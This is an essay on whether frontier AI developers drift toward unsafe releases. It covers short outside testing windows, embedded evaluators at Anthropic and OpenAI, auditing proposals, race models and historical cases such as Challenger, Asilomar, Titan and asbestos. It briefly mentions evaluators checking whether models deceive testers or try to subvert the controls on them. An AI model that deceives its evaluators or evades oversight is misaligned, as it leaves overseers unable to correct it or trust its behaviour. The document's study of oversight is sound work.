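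There are also signs of production pressure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long companies gave outside testers before a release. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These periods are short for finding rare failures. Companies' own staff may test for longer, so the figures mainly show that outsiders had little chance to find a problem and get the release postponed.

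The most detailed example of self-assessment comes from a dispute over one threshold at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company had to judge whether AI was already doubling the pace of its research. It wrote in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

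In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The estimate was so close to the threshold that both descriptions were defensible, and Anthropic published the one in which the warning had not yet been triggered. Drift consists of many small judgements like this. But Anthropic was considerably more open than Boeing was before the crashes. It wrote down its doubts, showed them to an outside evaluator and let that evaluator publish its disagreement.

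Evidence about information inside the companies is weaker, and much of it comes from safety researchers who left. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but they have direct knowledge. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues raise the worse possibility that developers who use their most advanced models internally, out of regulators' sight, may comply formally while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. Researchers who studied how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found this kind of "strategic overlooking".

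### Reasons to doubt the parallel

Barkett and colleagues studied only cases that ended in disaster, because only disasters leave such detailed records. They therefore say that the conditions they find at AI developers are consistent with drift but do not prove it. A company that revises its safety policy may be learning, or it may be relaxing its standards to keep up with a rival.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Frontier developers employ large safety teams, and some of their researchers publish work on how a model might deceive its testers. But they argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's later history supports their argument. After *Challenger* the agency had a detailed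 official account of its failings, yet in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after coming to treat strikes by falling insulating foam as routine.

Another difficulty is that deviance can only be judged against a standard. NASA's engineers could compare an eroded O-ring with a design that allowed no erosion. AI developers have few settled standards, and inspectors can't measure a model's tendency to deceive the way they can measure erosion in an O-ring. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. But the lack of settled standards also makes their theory hard to test. If nobody can say what the original standard was, nobody can show whether a company has departed from it.

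In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, which is evidence against drift's prediction that such tests will gradually lose the power to stop a release. AI developers have also recently accepted more outside oversight, having begun with almost none, whereas the FAA gradually gave up independence it once had.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

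Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before release, although OpenAI has also supported tests of earlier versions since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a model alone also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers all uses of the model or how staff respond to an alarm.

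METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Then, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators embedded in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

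In October, Anthropic began to carry out its promise by giving this access to a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Under the terms quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

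METR had been working on a separate assessment inside Anthropic since August, under looser redaction terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

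Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, so they now depend on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

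How much that improves matters depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too little. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic likens the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but bank examiners' powers come from law, so a bank cannot revoke them.

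### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with specific tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning training run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, chiefly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

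Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will receive at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish results about such models, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about models whose risks arise before release.

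The four groups have less freedom than Altman's promise suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule seriously limits a programme meant to counter structural secrecy, since a worried engineer may want to speak without managers knowing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

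NPR also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak later called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance over his dismissal, but the published terms do fall short of employee-like access.

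OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, rule out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In an earlier review, METR examined how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked it to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to a request for clearer criteria for its danger thresholds. METR did not change its conclusions, but even a minor redaction can matter, because someone looking for gradual drift in a standard needs to see how it changed between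 versions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often accept such delays, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. With a new model, however, the delay could last until after the release, when the finding can no longer influence the decision to release it.

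| Decision | At Anthropic, with METR | At OpenAI, with Apollo Research and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Remove parts of a report | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Block findings altogether | Anthropic has no veto over reports | Transluce may not publish on internal-only models |
| Disclose that redactions affected a report | METR | Apollo and Transluce |
| Release the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |

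Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore raise a warning above the managers responsible for a launch. But the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee's independence depends a good deal on which directors serve on it.

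### From evaluation to audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits closer to those of company accounts. Independent experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims. They would also examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. Audits would continue as systems changed, because a conclusion about a model can become outdated within days.

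The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues described the lowest level as the highest reached in practice as of January 2026. They recommended it for frontier AI generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The upper two are not yet feasible. An audit that meets the recommendation would therefore still take some of the company's claims on trust for now.

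Many of the safeguards address the kind of closeness that weakened the FAA. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit body, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help because even unpaid evaluators depend on developers for access and may hesitate to offend them.

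None of the proposal's eight design principles or eight recommendations gives auditors the power to stop a release. An audit could still affect a release if a calculating firm feared how investors, insurers or customers would react to a bad report, or if a drifting firm learned something its managers had missed. But Thiokol's engineers also had expertise and inside information, and their objections didn't stop NASA from launching Challenger.

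Barkett and colleagues would therefore give a developer's safety staff the authority to halt a deployment without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want outside evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer. A model would advance to the next stage of deployment only with positive evidence that it was safe, so inconclusive tests would again be a reason to wait.

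## Developers who would suffer the catastrophe themselves

Managers who overrule a safety team usually expect somebody else to bear the harm. Tobacco executives could choose not to smoke, and none of the managers who approved the *Challenger* launch was on board. A frontier developer's leaders would suffer a global catastrophe along with everyone else, which seems a good reason to expect more restraint from AI developers than from cigarette makers.

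AI developers would personally suffer only the worst outcomes. An executive whose model helps criminals shut down a hospital in another country faces little personal danger, like a cigarette maker who doesn't smoke. Some people in earlier industries were also exposed to the hazards of their products. Thomas Midgley of General Motors took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning and then went on promoting leaded gasoline.

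### A rule for holding back

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a firm releases a system, and *q* the chance if it holds back while its rivals continue. Let *L* be the firm's own loss in a catastrophe and *B* its gain from the release. Releasing is then worth *B* − *p* × *L* to the firm, and holding back is worth −*q* × *L*. The firm holds back if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

Shared exposure makes *L* very large. But the rule multiplies *L* by *p* − *q*, which is the part of the risk that the firm can remove by its own restraint, and rivals can make that part small. Here are some invented cases with *L* = 1000:

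| Situation | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *L* | *B* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival would cause the catastrophe | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 20 | Hold back |
| Rivals are nearly as dangerous | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10 | 20 | Release |
| The firm thinks its rivals are more dangerous | 0.05 | 0.06 | −10 | 20 | Release |
| The firm doubts the warning | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Release |
| The firm expects a very large gain | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 60 | Release |

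A firm that thinks its rivals are more dangerous would release even if *B* were zero, and a higher *L* gives it more reason to do so. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make a developer more or less likely to release, depending on what it believes about its competitors.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced this choice most clearly. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a group led by Robert Oppenheimer met in the summer of 1942 to study whether a fission explosion could set off a fusion bomb. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also start fusion in the surrounding air or water, a reaction that might then spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates their meeting to July 1943 but also places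 it three years before Hiroshima, which fits 1942 better.

Teller was mainly worried about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but the reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Further calculations soon convinced Teller as well, because they showed that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it.

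Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, deliberately choosing assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains". The first bomb was tested in July 1945, a year before the date on the report, but Häggström treats the report's closing call for further work as a doubt that the project overrode when it went ahead with the test.

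The threshold people usually cite comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. A Nautilus article casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoirs almost word for word. But as Kent had pointed out twenty years before the Nautilus article, Compton never corrected Buck's account, and he surely would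 have wanted to if it had misrepresented him on such a subject.

A small number of scientists and officials made the decision. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the public learned of the risk only many years later. Ord credits the physicists with checking, but points out that secrecy prevented outside review and that they badly wanted the bomb to be possible. He also doubts that their competence was enough. In 1954, many experts at the same laboratory predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo test. The bomb exploded with three times that force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

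Compton said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Under the hold-back rule, that choice makes sense only if *q* was low. If ignition had been physically possible, a German test would have caused it just as surely as an American one. Many of the scientists had joined because they believed Germany was working on a bomb, so by their own beliefs *q* was not much lower than *p*. The German programme never came close to a bomb, and Ord thinks that signs of American work slightly accelerated it. The physicists' fear of Germany was reasonable, but it made restraint seem less useful than it was.

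Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect. Nautilus, however, attributes Germany's failure to pursue the bomb to the physicists' doubt that they could finish it in time to affect the war.

Manhattan Project scientists' own exposure to the danger led them to calculate the risk seriously, which cigarette companies didn't do for their customers. It didn't lead them to hold back, because the result favoured going ahead. Nobody knows whether Arthur Compton would have stopped if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been one in a thousand.

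### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s suspended some genetic experiments over safety concerns. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to other DNA, and Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists persuaded him to halt the experiment because the bacteria might escape. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this kind. AI Impacts reports that researchers complied, though many disagreed.

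In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They recommended resuming most of the research under strict containment and keeping the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those recommendations into guidelines for the work it paid for.

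*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against crediting the scientists alone. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on whether to allow the experiments at all. A local board then met twice a week throughout the autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted the board's rules, which went beyond the federal ones by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

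The biologists paused although most of them thought the danger was small. Berg said in 2015 that the committee privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". In the hold-back rule, *p* was low, but so was every term on the other side. Waiting delayed each laboratory by some months and lost it no sales. Because the other laboratories waited too, *q* was close to zero and nobody lost a discovery to a less scrupulous rival. The NIH could later enforce the rules by withholding funding. AI developers have far more revenue at stake and no common funder.

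Scientists without these advantages have done worse. Since about 2005, some scientists who search for extraterrestrial life have wanted to send powerful messages into space, and others have objected that a hostile civilisation might hear them. In 2007 a committee in the field drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send such messages. The field never adopted it, and people were still sending messages in 2017. Everyone on Earth shares any risk, but any group with a suitable transmitter can act alone, and most of the senders think the danger is negligible.

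### The *Titan* submersible

A person can also be directly exposed to a danger, hear about it from experts and still go ahead. Stockton Rush was the chief executive of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, reported serious safety problems, including inadequate testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him. That March, more than thirty people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging it to follow an independent certification process. Rush regarded such warnings as attempts to obstruct innovation, and never had *Titan* certified.

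In June 2023 the hull imploded on a dive, killing Rush and four others. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the disaster had been preventable. It blamed OceanGate's design, certification and inspection practices, and found that the company had failed to investigate signs of damage to the hull after dives in 2022.

No competitor could have killed Rush by building a submersible, so *q* was zero and the whole risk was within his control. Only disbelief in the danger or an enormous *B* could have justified the dives, and disbelief fits what Rush said and did. By 2023 *Titan* had also returned safely from the wreck several times, and drift usually begins with such successes. The case shows that exposure doesn't guarantee caution, but one famous disaster can't show how often exposure fails to produce it.

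### Racing when everyone would lose

Rush had no rival to fear, but AI developers have several. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of rivals mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model assumes that a disaster would ruin all of them equally.

Each of the *n* teams has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, and its AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's hostility. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

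Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. It depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*n* × *e* − *e* + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses *s* = *d* / *e*, where *d* is its lead over the next team. At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it.

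Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team simply chooses full safety. With *μ* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and greater hostility between them both raise the risk in this model. A larger *μ* lowers it, because skill then decides the race more often than recklessness does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information also makes the race more dangerous. The risk in the table is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, since a team that doesn't know whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. But at moderate hostility, the race is somewhat safer when every team's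 capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

The percentages depend heavily on *e*, which compares losing to a rival with dying in a disaster. If a team considers extinction a thousand times worse than losing, *e* is 0.001. When two such teams know each other's capabilities, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent, but when each knows only its own, the risk is still about 33 percent. A team that slows down may then lose to a weaker one that has cut safety further. This resembles the argument about "less responsible" competitors that Samuel Marks described at Anthropic, and it doesn't require anyone to be greedy or spiteful.

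Real developers can watch one another and change course, which the teams in this model cannot. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm continues, roughly, as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster. If another year of progress would add 30 percent to profits and carry a 10 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the chance of disaster exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

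If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they do stop at that point. A firm that quits knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, quit as well. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. If a firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a middling level of trust, faster detection can make things worse for a while, since each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

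The two models differ on the effects of information partly because they concern different facts. A developer may be tempted to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but it may be able to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that developers who want a slowdown should make it easy for others to verify what they are training. But their model has only two firms, and it treats a disaster as no worse than losing all future profits, which leaves out most of the reason a person would have to stop.

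*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a larger immediate payoff, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The size of the risk affected players' behaviour, as did their early choices, their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind. Participants could lose only a payoff in a game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an executive would treat a real chance of death. But the results suggest that raising people's personal risk won't by itself remove the pressure to keep up.

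A developer may be able to lower *q* by holding back, rather than having to treat it as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and so rejects the view that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of holding back would depend on the opponent's motives. A rival that races mainly out of fear might slow down, while one that wants the market for itself would probably take it.

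### Doubt, small shares and large rewards

Even without rivals, the people in charge may not believe the warning. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price takes these figures from the physicist Richard Feynman's part of the *Challenger* inquiry. A thousandfold disagreement about *p* can easily outweigh any difference in *L*. Being at risk themselves may even make people less likely to believe the warning, since someone who has devoted a career to a technology has strong reasons not to believe that it will kill their children.

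A decision-maker also bears only a tiny share of the total loss. AI Impacts notes that Compton's reported threshold of three in a million is about the risk of death from a single skydive, which many people accept for fun. Across the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths. In the hold-back example with *q* = 0, a firm that counts only its own loss would release whenever *p* is below 2 percent. If it gave equal weight to a loss of 1000 for each of 8 billion people, it would release only if *p* were below 2.5 in a trillion.

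Physicists have publicly made the mistake of judging a worldwide risk by how small it is for one person. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a group of them whether its new particle collider could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They gave theoretical reasons why it could not, which most experts found convincing. They also derived upper limits on the risk from the Moon's survival despite cosmic rays. Kent objected that they had called a limit of around 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error", and they withdrew the remark. A second group put its limit at 2 in 100 million and called it safe. That risk is trivial for one physicist, but Kent calculates that it allows for up to 120 expected deaths worldwide, which no laboratory could get permission to cause. Kent proposes that people with no stake in an experiment agree on acceptable limits in advance.

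The gain can also be personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. For someone who expects AI to save their own life or a relative's, delay could mean that person's death, a risk no tobacco executive faced. This motive is decent, but it raises *B*, especially for people who are old or ill and have the least time to wait.

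### What developers say they fear

AI executives can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and OpenAI's Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." Both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction that year, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

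Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit, but the two numbers measure different things. Compton was referring to a single project that the Americans could have cancelled. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including systems that other companies build, so most of it may belong to *q*. An executive can consistently believe that AI has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster and that their own company's withdrawal would barely change that figure.

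The companies' origins make this belief easy to hold. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group started its company believing that somebody else would otherwise build the technology badly. In the hold-back rule, this belief means that *p* is lower than *q*, in which case greater fear of catastrophe gives a developer more reason to compete.

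In 2026 the same people began asking for a slowdown, almost always a collective one. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Hassabis was asked at Davos in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but didn't demand one immediately.

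Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days. Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major developers but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. One was the US government, which replied that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

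These developers have changed their conduct less than their language. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and in October METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This doesn't prove bad faith, because acceleration already under way in September would take time to reverse. There has been some unilateral restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident to feel real "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. But that pause followed an incident in OpenAI's own systems, where holding back removes a danger that no rival would create in the same way.

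Executives may be calling for a collective slowdown because they know it won't happen. But their behaviour is also consistent with the hold-back rule, under which a frightened developer with *q* close to *p* would keep going and ask for everybody to be stopped. The two explanations predict different behaviour once a binding limit becomes possible. A sincere developer should accept a limit that costs it money and let rivals verify its compliance, as nuclear operators already let one another inspect their plants.

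Amodei has at least proposed such a limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's follow-up essay, whose principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own successors). Such a law would lower *q* for every American developer at once. It would not directly restrain Chinese developers, so how much restraint it made rational would still depend on what American executives believed about China.

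## How soon harm appears, who sees it and who is blamed

Most harm from a technology is far smaller than a global catastrophe, so the people who released it suffer only if somebody makes their company pay. How much they expect it to pay depends partly on how long the harm takes to appear after a product's release (latency) and on whether anyone can trace it to a particular product and company (attribution).

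When harm is slow to appear, a firm can easily keep selling the product. The revenue comes in immediately, and the managers who earn it may have retired before anyone falls ill. Until then the product looks safe, so a drifting firm doesn't notice the problem and a calculating one has little to fear. If the harm is also spread thinly over many people who might have fallen ill anyway, few victims realise they have a claim and fewer can prove it.

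### What a firm can expect to pay

Suppose a product will do damage *D*. Let *a* be the chance that victims trace the damage to the firm and make it pay, *W* the firm's assets, *r* its yearly discount rate and *t* the delay in years. On the day of release, the firm's expected cost is

*a* × min(*D*, *W*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

The formula uses min(*D*, *W*), the smaller of the two amounts, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Dividing by (1 + *r*)^*t* makes distant bills count for less. At 8 percent, a firm can cover a bill of 100 due in thirty years by investing about 10 today.

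With invented figures and a discount rate of 8 percent, the formula gives very different results for different kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | *a* | *t* | Damage compared with assets | Firm's expected cost as a share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and hard to trace | 0.3 | 30 years | Smaller | 3% |
| Fast and easy to trace | 0.9 | 0.1 years | Smaller | 89% |
| Fast and easy to trace, but enormous | 0.9 | 0.1 years | Ten times larger | 9% |

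A firm gains by selling a product that earns it 20 for every 100 of damage if the harm is slow to appear or too large for the firm to pay for, but not if it appears quickly and the firm can pay. When harm is slow, delay reduces the firm's expected payment more than poor attribution does. Even with attribution (*a*) at 0.9, a firm facing a thirty-year delay would expect to pay about 9 percent of the damage.

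The formula describes a firm that decides by calculation, and it leaves out lost customers, criminal charges and new regulation, any of which can cost the firm more than damages. It also treats the harm as certain, so a firm that thinks the harm is unlikely would multiply the result by its estimate of the probability of harm.

### Asbestos

The lung scarring caused by asbestos usually took years to appear. In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke described the scarred lungs of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in an English asbestos mill and died at 33. Her employer had refused her compensation and denied that asbestos was poisonous. For a British government study published in 1930, the medical inspector Edward Merewether examined 363 textile workers and found scarring in about a quarter of them. The share was about four in five among those who had spent twenty years or more in the trade, so a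 factory full of recent recruits would have looked healthy.

The cancers caused by asbestos took longer to appear. Richard Doll linked asbestos work to lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Britain's asbestos use peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, but its yearly deaths from mesothelioma did not level off until the 2010s.

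Large legal bills came after the medical evidence. Clarence Borel, an American who had installed insulation since 1936, sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died before the trial. He had handled many companies' products, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused his illness. In 1973 a federal appeals court held the manufacturers jointly liable anyway, which raised *a* for the whole industry. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. By the early 2000s about 730,000 Americans had made claims, and more than seventy companies had gone bankrupt.

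Asbestos companies did eventually pay, and some lost everything. But a Johns-Manville manager in 1935 who discounted at 8 percent a year would have valued each dollar due in 1982 at less than three cents. A manager who did this calculation would have found little financial reason to stop selling asbestos, although the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone did it.

### When the damage is larger than the company

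The limit *W* also reduced what Johns-Manville's victims were paid. The trust that took over the company's asbestos debts soon ran short of money, and from 1995 it paid about ten cents for each dollar of an approved claim.

Economists and lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this limit changes a firm's behaviour before any accident happens. Because the firm can lose only what it owns, it treats an accident that would ruin a city much like one that would ruin only the firm, and it takes too little care.

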